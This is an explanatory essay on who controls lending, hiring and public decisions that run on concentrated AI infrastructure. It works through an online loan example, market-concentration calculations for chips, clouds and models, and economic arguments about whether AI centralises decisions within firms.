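# Who Controls Economic and Political Decisions When They Run on Shared AI Infrastructure, and Who Gains

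## What control over a decision means, and the layers of AI infrastructure

Banks, employers, retailers and public agencies now make many of their decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems score loan applicants, rank job candidates and flag benefit claims for review. Few of these institutions build such systems from the ground up. They rely on AI infrastructure, which consists of the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications used to make the decisions. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a few companies in a few countries hold the most advanced models and the chips and data centres behind them. Whether this gives those companies a say over loans, jobs and benefits depends on what "control" means.

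### One loan, from the application down to the chip

A person in the United States applies online for a personal loan through Upstart, which runs a lending marketplace for banks and credit unions. The applicant sees only the top layer, the application, which consists of the website, the forms, and the software that checks identity and income and returns an offer or a refusal. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, reports that the marketplace produced about 983,000 loans worth $7.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and that 91% of loans went through with no human intervention by Upstart. That percentage counts only loans that people received, so it doesn't show how often an employee looks at an application that fails.

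The layer below the application is the model, software that has learned from past data to estimate something, here the risk that a borrower will not repay. Upstart builds its own statistical models from its repayment records, the information applicants enter, and the files of credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing histories. Many other applications instead use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one developer trains and many firms adapt. OpenAI and Anthropic are leading suppliers.

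Upstart runs its model on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A cloud service rents out computing power and storage over the internet. The machines are kept in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers with their own power and cooling. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, companies that own very large fleets of data centres. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs AI processors, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures advanced chips, SK Hynix of South Korea makes the fast memory that works beside them, and ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits. A credit model like Upstart's probably needs far less of this hardware than a large language model does, so a shortage of the best chips would hurt a chatbot developer long before it hurt a lender.

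*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, sorts the industry slightly differently, into five layers. It counts data centres and clouds as one layer and gives training data and data tools a layer of their own. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identified 1,246 firms in 32 economies that produce AI goods or services, with China and the United States as the biggest markets. But the listed US giants have spread across layers, from an average of two each in the early 2000s to three to four recently. Frost and his co-authors found this by using a language model to read the business descriptions in American companies' annual filings. The specialist chipmakers have mostly stayed in their own layer. OpenAI and Anthropic still have little presence in chips and clouds, though both are building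 capacity there through partnerships and investment deals. A company that spans several layers often sells a service to customers while using the same service for its own products, so a customer's supplier may also be its competitor.

### The right to decide and the control of the decision

If the marketplace turns the applicant down, the bank has formally refused the loan. Upstart's arrangements depend on its partner banks and credit unions being the "true lenders" in law, which lets them apply the interest rules of their home states. The bank therefore holds the decision right, the recognised power to make a given decision. But Upstart says that "our models and our lending partners" establish the requirements an applicant must satisfy. Control is the ability to set, block or reverse a decision, with or without the decision right, and here the bank shares it with a software company.

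Long before anyone applied the distinction to AI, Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* separated formal authority within firms, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". People with formal authority are most likely to lack real authority when they know less than whoever advises them. A loan officer who sees a score but cannot work out how it was produced has little basis for overruling it. Upstart warns its investors that explaining a specific model output to a regulator may be "difficult, costly or impractical".

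In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and passes the score to banks. SCHUFA does not grant or refuse loans itself. The court still held that the score counts as an automated individual decision, which EU data protection law prohibits in principle, in so far as banks give it a determining role in granting credit. The court relied on the fact that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to refusal, in a passage reproduced by the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023). If German banks had often lent to people with poor scores, the score would have been only advice. Looking at what happens in practice seems the right way to identify control in general, because contracts and job titles show only who is authorised to decide.

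### Owning, using, overriding and depending

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their own will "despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Including resistance in the definition is useful because an observer can see who controls a decision when two parties want different things. While the bank, the software company and the investors all want the same applicants approved, an observer cannot tell which of them is in control.

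Applying that test requires distinguishing between owning an AI system, using it, being able to override it, and merely depending on it. In the loan example, different parties have these relations to the system.

| Party | Relation to the system | Effect on loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart | Owns the models and the application | Sets approval requirements together with the banks, and can change the models |
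| Bank or credit union | Uses the models and can partly override them | Adds credit requirements of its own, and can leave because the agreements are non-exclusive |
| Institutional investors | Depend on the models' risk estimates; bought 61% of the loan principal in the first half of 2026 | Demand a target return, which changes who gets an offer and at what price |
| Credit bureau | Owns much of the data | Shapes the score through its records, errors included |
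| Amazon | Owns the cloud | Could halt every decision by ending the service, but does not choose among applicants |
| Applicant | Depends on all of the above | Can apply elsewhere |

A list of owners doesn't show how much control Amazon or the investors have over lending in this chain. Amazon is by far the largest company in it but has no part in choosing who gets a loan. Its only power is to stop everything at once. The investors own no part of the system, but they can exclude a whole class of borrowers through the return they ask for.

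Concentrated ownership can even give users more room to decide for themselves. The World Bank points out that the concentration that makes poorer countries dependent also lets them adapt an existing model to their languages and needs without spending billions to build one. Conversely, Germany has many separately owned banks, but if most of them follow one agency's score, control over who gets credit is far more concentrated than bank ownership would suggest.

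Ownership can still be harmful. Stead and Hobbs argue that an actor who controls indispensable infrastructure could use it to dictate terms to governments and industries and to resist regulation. The argument is sound if the infrastructure really is indispensable, which one can check by looking at the switching cost, meaning what a user loses in money, time or function by moving to another supplier. Upstart expects delays and additional expense if it ever has to replace AWS. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a move would cost a lender $5 million and that rival clouds are otherwise just as good. The present supplier can then raise its prices or attach unwelcome conditions until the added burden reaches about $5 million, after which the lender does better to leave. If the switching cost is near zero, even a supplier with most of the market would find it hard to dictate terms, at least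 while its rivals have spare capacity.

### Losing control when nobody gains it

It is tempting to treat control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the bank loses somebody else must have picked up. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give good reasons to drop that picture. They define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list what it takes:

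- The person or institution must be able to choose goals and revise them.
- It needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening.
- It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- Its parts must pull in roughly the same direction.

Any of these can fail without anyone benefiting. One of their examples is a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can examine. It can no longer reach reliable verdicts, but no forger gains the power to decide cases. Similarly, a long AWS outage would stop banks from lending through Upstart's platform and leave applicants waiting, but Amazon would gain no influence over credit.

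Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A bank that accepts every score it receives has lost control of individual loans, but it may still decide how much it lends in total and at what return. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them, concerns the highest level, whole societies.

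Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists whom Chin and colleagues discuss, object to this way of talking about control. They hold that outsiders can only disturb a complex social system, not control it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as shaping conditions instead of issuing commands, are very close to what Chin and colleagues call control. This reply matters for AI infrastructure because suppliers rarely issue commands. They set prices, defaults and terms of service. If those reliably produce the outcomes a supplier wants, it makes little sense to say the supplier has no control.

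### Income, political power and welfare

Control over decisions matters because of what it does to people, and three kinds of effect need separate treatment.

Effects on income concern how much money people receive and from what source. Economists track this partly through the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital such as machines, software and buildings. If national income is 100 and wages come to 60, the labour share is 60%. If AI raises national income to 150 and wages to 75, the labour share falls to 50%, although workers as a group earn a quarter more than before. A falling labour share therefore shows that owners are gaining faster than workers, not that workers are getting poorer. Rent is income above what is needed to keep a supplier producing, and it usually comes from market power. If a chipmaker would willingly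 supply a chip for $10,000, research costs included, and sells it for $25,000, it earns $15,000 of rent. High switching costs are one common source of rent.

Effects on political power are changes in people's ability to influence the rules they live under and the officials who apply them. People can exert this influence through votes and courts, and also by withholding the things Stead and Hobbs name: labour, purchases, military service and cooperation with government.

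Welfare here means how well people's lives go, not welfare payments. It includes health, security, time and dignity as well as money. If a family's benefit stops by mistake and resumes two months later with the missed payments included, the family loses no income over the year but may have had a dreadful two months.

The three kinds of effect can move in opposite directions. Upstart says its models have generally led to more approvals and lower interest rates than traditional lending. If the company is right, borrowers are better off in income and probably in welfare, but they have no more say than before over how a lender judges them. An assessment of shared AI infrastructure that covers only one kind of effect can easily mislead readers about the other two.

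### How worried experts are

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. Following the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, saw each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own, over three rounds between September and November 2025. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" ranked fourth for severity, with a mean of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little. When every expert picked three top concerns, 23.5% included this one, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

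The experts also gave it, on average, an 18% probability of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no further measures, and 11% if they take pragmatic ones. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They note that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry more than their peers, that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and that no historical base rate exists for this risk. The category also combines the concentration of power with the unequal sharing of gains. Either can occur without the other, and we can't tell from the score which one worried the panel. Perhaps more tellingly, the panel judged the users of AI extremely vulnerable to this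 risk, while it rated the providers of AI infrastructure the least vulnerable party for most of the 24 risks.

### The order of an assessment

Whether a shared AI base concentrates control, and what that does to people, breaks down into questions that are best taken in this order:

1. How concentrated is the supply of each layer?
2. Does AI move decisions to the centre of an organisation or out to its edges?
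3. Do institutions that share the same models still decide separately?
4. Who can set, stop or withdraw the system, and what would it cost the others to leave?
5. What do automated public decisions do to the people subject to them?
6. Who gains income, and who loses it?
7. Would governments still answer to citizens whose work they needed less?
8. Which measures would spread control or income more widely?

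## Measuring how concentrated each layer is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), calculated by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives big firms extra weight. A firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so a market at 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms.

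To apply the index to AI infrastructure, an assessor can proceed as follows:

1. Pick one layer and define the market, meaning what buyers get there and which buyers matter.
2. List the suppliers.
3. Estimate each supplier's share, in a unit that suits the layer.
4. Square the shares and add them up.
5. Find out what else the buyers could use, and what their switching cost would be.

The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends heavily on what counts as the market.

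### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, builds the estimate from company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' figures. It measures chips by computing power, with one Nvidia H100 processor as the unit, so a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

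By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Five American hyperscalers owned most of them.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions, rounded) | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 | 71% | 1,239 |

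The remaining 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) and many others. This share adds almost nothing to the index if it is split among hundreds of owners, and about 140 points if a handful of companies as large as Oracle own all of it. The HHI for ownership is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,380, equivalent to a market of seven or eight owners with equal shares.

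The estimates are uncertain, but not enough to change that conclusion. Epoch estimates Google's own chips, called TPUs, at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Using the top of the range raises the index by only about 65 points.

US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. Stinson's *FTC and DOJ Announce Final Merger Guidelines*, a law firm's summary, says the 2023 guidelines lowered this threshold from the 2,500 set in 2010 and added a separate presumption against mergers that give one firm more than 30% of the market. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* criticised the draft guidelines for making a 100-point increase enough for a challenge when a merger leaves the index above 1,800. The guidelines date from the Biden administration, but the heads of both agencies later decided to keep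 them for stability, according to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*.

Concentration in the ownership of AI chips is well under the threshold. A merger of Google and Microsoft would add 2 × 25 × 17.5 = 875 points and raise the index to at least 2,114, so the authorities would presume the merger illegal. Concentration is also rising without mergers. Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies held 63% of the total in early 2024, so they gained eight percentage points in under two years.

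### The same chips in a different market

A bank that rents computing power needs to know how concentrated the rental market is, and no published figures establish that. Figures on who owns the world's computing power include capacity the bank can't rent. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps part of its fleet for search, advertising and its own models.

A rough calculation puts the HHI for rented chips between about 1,400 and 2,850, a range that includes the 1,800 line. The calculation counts half of Google's machine-learning capacity, because Google has said that about half goes to its cloud division. It leaves out Chinese companies and SpaceX, and assumes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out everything they own. The HHI is at the low end if many small cloud companies rent out all the other chips, and at the high end if they rent out none. These assumptions are crude, since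 Microsoft and Amazon also use chips themselves.

Governments may need to measure concentration by country instead of by company. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share alone adds 72² = 5,184 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated by country. For a ministry in Kenya or Brazil that worries about US export rules, the five hyperscalers compete on price, but all of them are under US jurisdiction.

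### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear among the owners because they rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is unclear whether it or OpenAI used more.

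If these five were the whole market for frontier development, its HHI would be about 2,200. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, with OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20%. That share depends on how long buyers take to install their chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the September estimates put the five labs' share at 38%. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the labs used about half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

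The two independent labs have been growing faster than the industry. If they used 20% of the world's computing power today and quadrupled their amount every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, and such growth would eventually need far more spending on chips than the world economy now supports. It is still a reason to track users as well as owners, because a company with no chips of its own could end up directing most of the world's supply through rental contracts.

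Labs that rent computing power depend on their suppliers, so they have spread their business across several. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and has added Google and Amazon. Anthropic started with Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave, and in 2026 agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centre space built by xAI, a direct competitor. Having several suppliers protects a lab if one cuts it off, but helps much less with price when every supplier has no spare capacity. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though this layer's ownership index, the HHI, is below the official threshold. The HHI doesn't measure spare capacity, so an assessor also has to check prices and waiting times.

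### Chip design and chip manufacturing

The index is much higher one layer down, in chip design. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about 65% of the 20 million, which contributes 4,225 points. Google's TPUs make up nearly 20%, which adds almost 400. Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the remainder, so the total is around 4,700 to 4,850.

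Even this figure understates the concentration most buyers face. Google built its TPUs for its own data centres, and outsiders could rent but not buy them. Without TPUs, the total falls to about 16 million, Nvidia's share rises to 81%, and Nvidia alone contributes about 6,600 points to the index. This may be changing. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Bogaart et al. report that TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

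Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Estimates of TSMC's share often cover all kinds of chips, but its share of AI processors can be estimated from Epoch's ownership data. TSMC makes the AI processors that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design. The main exception is Huawei, which sells mostly to Chinese companies. Those companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and part of that is in Nvidia chips. TSMC must therefore have made about 95% or more of the total, which alone gives an HHI above 9,000. TSMC depends on ASML, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced circuits, so the market for those machines has an HHI of 10,000.

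The layers differ this much because a newcomer faces different obstacles in each. To own AI chips, a company needs money, electricity and a place in the queue, which many companies can get. To design them, it must also persuade programmers to leave software they have written for Nvidia's products. To manufacture them, it needs factories costing tens of billions of dollars and a great deal of tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily write down or hand over. For example, an engineer learns over years why one production step ruins a batch of wafers. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that anybody with a copy and enough hardware can run.

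### Models, and how far the open ones trail

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantive companies that sell access to closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. A market with four firms scores at least 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index whatever their shares, so the closed market by itself is highly concentrated. Whether closed models should be treated as a separate market depends on how well open-weight models can replace them.

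Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the result depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

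Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on general ability in the first part of 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months for the same field in the summer, down from six to ten for earlier models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to what a business would notice on its own unpublished tasks. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

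Open-weight models limit what a closed supplier can charge even when they lag by ten months. In an invented example, a bank pays a developer $2 million a year for a model that summarises loan applications. An open-weight model that does the job equally well would cost $800,000 a year to run, plus $600,000 once to switch. Over three years that comes to $3 million, or $1 million a year, so the developer has to cut its price to about that or lose the bank. It can charge more only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet.

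Such a move can require very little technical work. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried the model on launch day with a general command that works for any service using OpenAI's request format. Moonshot charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only slightly higher on one widely used index. A bank would spend much more than Willison did, because it would have to test the new model on its own cases and satisfy its regulator. The switching cost should include that expense, which varies far more between users than the model's price does.

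Open weights do less to reduce dependence on the lower layers. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone fill the memory of 14 H100 chips. A bank that switches from OpenAI to Ergo will probably rent those chips from a hyperscaler, possibly Amazon.

### Will the concentration last?

A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can produce the same total output at a lower cost than two. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, add that parts of the supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree about models.

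The dispute over natural monopoly starts with fixed costs. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, while answering one more question costs little. Goldstein and Salib reply that fixed costs matter only in proportion to demand. They use figures of about $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion a year to answer ChatGPT's users, and $13 billion of revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, one firm would spend $6 billion to serve the market, and two firms with a model each would spend $7 billion between them. One firm is still cheaper, so the market meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly, at least while an answer costs the same whoever supplies it. But the second model adds only a sixth to the total cost, and the revenue easily covers both firms' spending.

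Their $1 billion figure is too low for a company at the frontier because it covers a training run but not the experiments that come before it. According to Epoch's documentation, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and roughly half of its capacity went to research and training. That puts the fixed cost nearer $8 billion. The whole reported computing bill was higher than the company's revenue that year. Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses of frontier companies to investment in research and growth. They are surely right, but a rival that wants to lead has to make the same investment.

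Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case that other developers can follow the leaders closely. A model's ability rises slowly with the computing power used to train it, so a slightly worse model costs far less to train. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level about every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million model costs $12.5 million to match after two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek beat that rate. OpenAI had spent over $100 million training GPT-4, released in March 2023, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a clearly superior model for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this sum excludes DeepSeek's research. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for that research. The lags of open-weight models in late 2026 fit their account well.

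According to the data-feedback argument, more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users, until nobody can catch the leader. Goldstein and Salib consider this out of date. Developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This depends more on well-designed problems than on having many users. They concede that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. The evidence so far supports them. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, yet the top closed model in Raschka's December ranking came from Anthropic. Anthropic's annualised revenue also grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which would be unlikely if nobody could catch the leader.

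Their case is weakest on switching costs, where they say little beyond suggesting that consumers may be happy to pay for more than one model. An individual can do that easily, but a hospital that has built a model into its records system may not be able to, and there is no good public data on what such users would lose by switching.

Goldstein and Salib also limit their conclusion to models. They accept that chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated, and they take no position on how long that will last. Their main mechanism, a rapid fall in the cost of catching up, has no obvious counterpart in chip manufacturing, and it has not stopped the hyperscalers' share of computing power from rising.

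The outcome is harder to predict when one company operates in several layers. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over its customers' models. Barnett (2026) replies that the large platforms face serious competition from each other and from specialists, and sees little basis for antitrust action yet. Google's TPUs are evidence for both views. They are the main reason Nvidia designed 65% of the world's AI computing power rather than 81%, and Goldstein and Salib cite them as an example of successful entry. But they also make up almost four fifths of the computing power Google owns. Without them, Google would have about 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Oracle, instead of the largest fleet in the world.

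## Judging whether AI moves decisions to the centre or to the edge

An organisation that gets its AI from one of a few suppliers still has to choose who inside it makes each decision. A supermarket chain can give every branch manager an AI system to help order stock, or its head office can use the same system to order for all the branches. Economists were arguing about this kind of choice long before AI, beginning with who should make economic decisions for a whole country.

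### Hayek's argument about knowledge

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. They were answering Ludwig von Mises, who had argued that unless factories and machines were privately owned, they would have no genuine market prices, so planners could not work out where best to use them.

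Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planning board could ever have enough information. Experts can collect scientific knowledge and give it to planners, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. Statistics don't capture this knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Some local knowledge is also tacit, so the person who has it could not pass it on even if asked. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

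The man on the spot also needs to know how his choices fit with other people's, and Hayek thought prices give him most of that information. If a tin mine closes, users of tin see that it costs more and use less of it, without having to hear about the mine.

Hayek argued that the choice between central and local planning depends on whether it is easier to give the centre all the knowledge scattered among individuals or to give those individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. AI could make both easier, so economists who accept his reasoning can still disagree about where AI will move decisions.

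### Ownership as a fallback

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI favours the centre. They have in mind transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café franchise with two cafés, and it runs in three steps:

1. The parties agree on who will own the cafés.
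2. Each party puts in effort that no contract can fully specify. A manager might learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, while headquarters might improve the supply system.
3. They produce, then bargain over the proceeds. Each receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount a party adds to the group over all the orders in which the parties could have joined.

Ownership determines what people can fall back on if bargaining fails. A manager who owns her café can keep it open without headquarters, while one who doesn't own it leaves with nothing. A manager with a better fallback can expect to keep more of the return on her effort, so she will make more effort.

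Two numbers then determine the result. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only hers. If λ is 1.5, her effort is worth 50% more under joint direction. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could produce without headquarters. It ranges from 0, where she can do nothing alone, to 1, where she does as well alone as with headquarters.

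Suppose that an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $6 to what she and headquarters can earn from her café. In half of the possible orders she joins before headquarters, so only what she can do alone counts. In one order out of six she joins when only headquarters is there. In the remaining third she joins last, and that part of her reward is the same whoever owns the cafés. Leaving it out, the hour earns her:

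- λ × $6 × 1/6 = λ dollars if headquarters owns the cafés
- $6 × 1/6 + α × $6 × 1/2 = 1 + 3α dollars if she owns hers

When λ is greater than 1 + 3α, the manager has more reason to make an effort under central ownership. With α at 0.2, that threshold is 1.6. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it is the owner, so above the threshold both invest more and central ownership produces a larger total.

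The condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. If λ is 1.4 and α is 0.2, managers put in less effort under central ownership but headquarters puts in more. Central ownership is still better if headquarters' effort matters enough, which the formula can't determine. So even if a chain falls below the threshold, it doesn't follow that its managers should own the cafés.

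Brynjolfsson and Hitzig get Hayek's conclusion by adding the assumption that a manager's knowledge cannot leave her head and that her café is worthless without it. When headquarters bargains with one manager, the other café is therefore useless to it, because it lacks the knowledge needed to run that café. Headquarters gains nothing from owning both cafés, while each manager still loses her fallback, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

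### How AI changes the model

AI can weaken that assumption by codifying local knowledge, or turning it into data or model parameters that can be copied. Systems now learn from sales records, recorded customer calls and the way experienced staff handle problems. Hayek's shopkeeper might have known which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can find that out from its sales records. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the 1 + 3α condition applies again.

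This removes the reason local ownership always won, but λ still has to be large enough for central ownership to be better. Hairdressers who share little more than a brand name probably have a λ close to 1, so their head office would have no good reason to run the salons even if it held every client's record.

AI also increases the amount of information headquarters can process. A head office that receives data from every site may only have time to act on a few of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the number of sites N and the number headquarters can process K. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

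λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two sites, both processed by headquarters, the threshold is again 1 + 3α. With ten sites and α at 0.2, the bracket is about 1.24. If headquarters can process only four of the ten sites, N/K is 2.5 and the threshold is about 3.1. If it can process all ten, the threshold is about 1.24, and even a modest gain from coordination is enough to meet it.

Part of that fall comes from the harsh assumption that a manager gets no benefit from working with headquarters if headquarters owns the site but cannot process its information. A real café still sells coffee when nobody at head office reads its figures. If unprocessed sites keep their ordinary value and miss only the coordination gain, the condition becomes λ > 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1), and the threshold falls much less.

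| Sites headquarters can process, out of 10 | Threshold for λ in the original model | Threshold if unprocessed sites keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 2.07 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The direction is the same in both versions, so the basic argument still holds. In the second, though, greater processing capacity appears to have a much weaker effect, and a chain with a λ of 1.7 would already have favoured the centre when its head office could handle only four sites. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also use the same λ however many sites headquarters coordinates, which they admit is a strong assumption.

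### Goldfarb's reply

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of their chapter, Goldfarb thinks AI could just as well move decisions outwards. He points out that in many franchises a manual already describes the local routines, while the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. If AI can copy tacit knowledge, it can copy what headquarters knows too. An independent restaurant owner could then forecast demand and manage stock in ways that used to require a large company.

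He also expects individuals to gain abilities that only whole departments had before. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals working with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He expects access to spread quickly, as it did with personal computers and the internet. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. These changes would not necessarily be good for society, since they would also give more people the means to run cyberattacks or misinformation campaigns.

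In the model's terms, Goldfarb argues that AI raises α. With ten sites, all of them processed, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the threshold from 1.24 to 1.98. A chain with a λ of 1.5 would exceed the first threshold but not the second.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge may become transferable too, but maintain that the centre keeps its advantage where λ is high and α is low. That is correct, but Goldfarb questions whether α will stay low.

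The model also limits the gains from coordination to sites that headquarters owns. Goldfarb's counterexample is online platforms such as Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, where sellers buy logistics, payments and analytics as services but still choose what to sell and at what price. If an independent café can buy coordination this way, it has less reason to join a chain. However, a platform that can change its fees or search rankings has some control over its sellers, and how much depends on their switching costs.

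Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that AI strengthens headquarters while leaving local managers about as dependent on it as before. They let knowledge move and K rise, but hold α constant. If AI raises α substantially, or lets independent businesses coordinate without a common owner, their conclusion no longer follows. The theory doesn't rule this out, and the outcome could easily differ between industries. An airline's λ is probably high however much AI helps its station managers, because every flight has to fit into one network of aircraft and crews, whereas a law firm's offices depend on each other much less.

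### When the centre would still leave decisions alone

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons why some decisions might remain local even with very capable AI:

- People may keep an advantage in physical skills, in reading other people's faces and voices, and in rare cases with little data. Experienced radiologists, for instance, have seen unusual conditions that a system trained on common ones may miss.
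- Signals take time to travel. Trading systems, military drones and Mars rovers sometimes have to act before a distant controller could respond.
- Contracts between AI systems would be incomplete too, so a local system may need the right to decide when something unforeseen happens.
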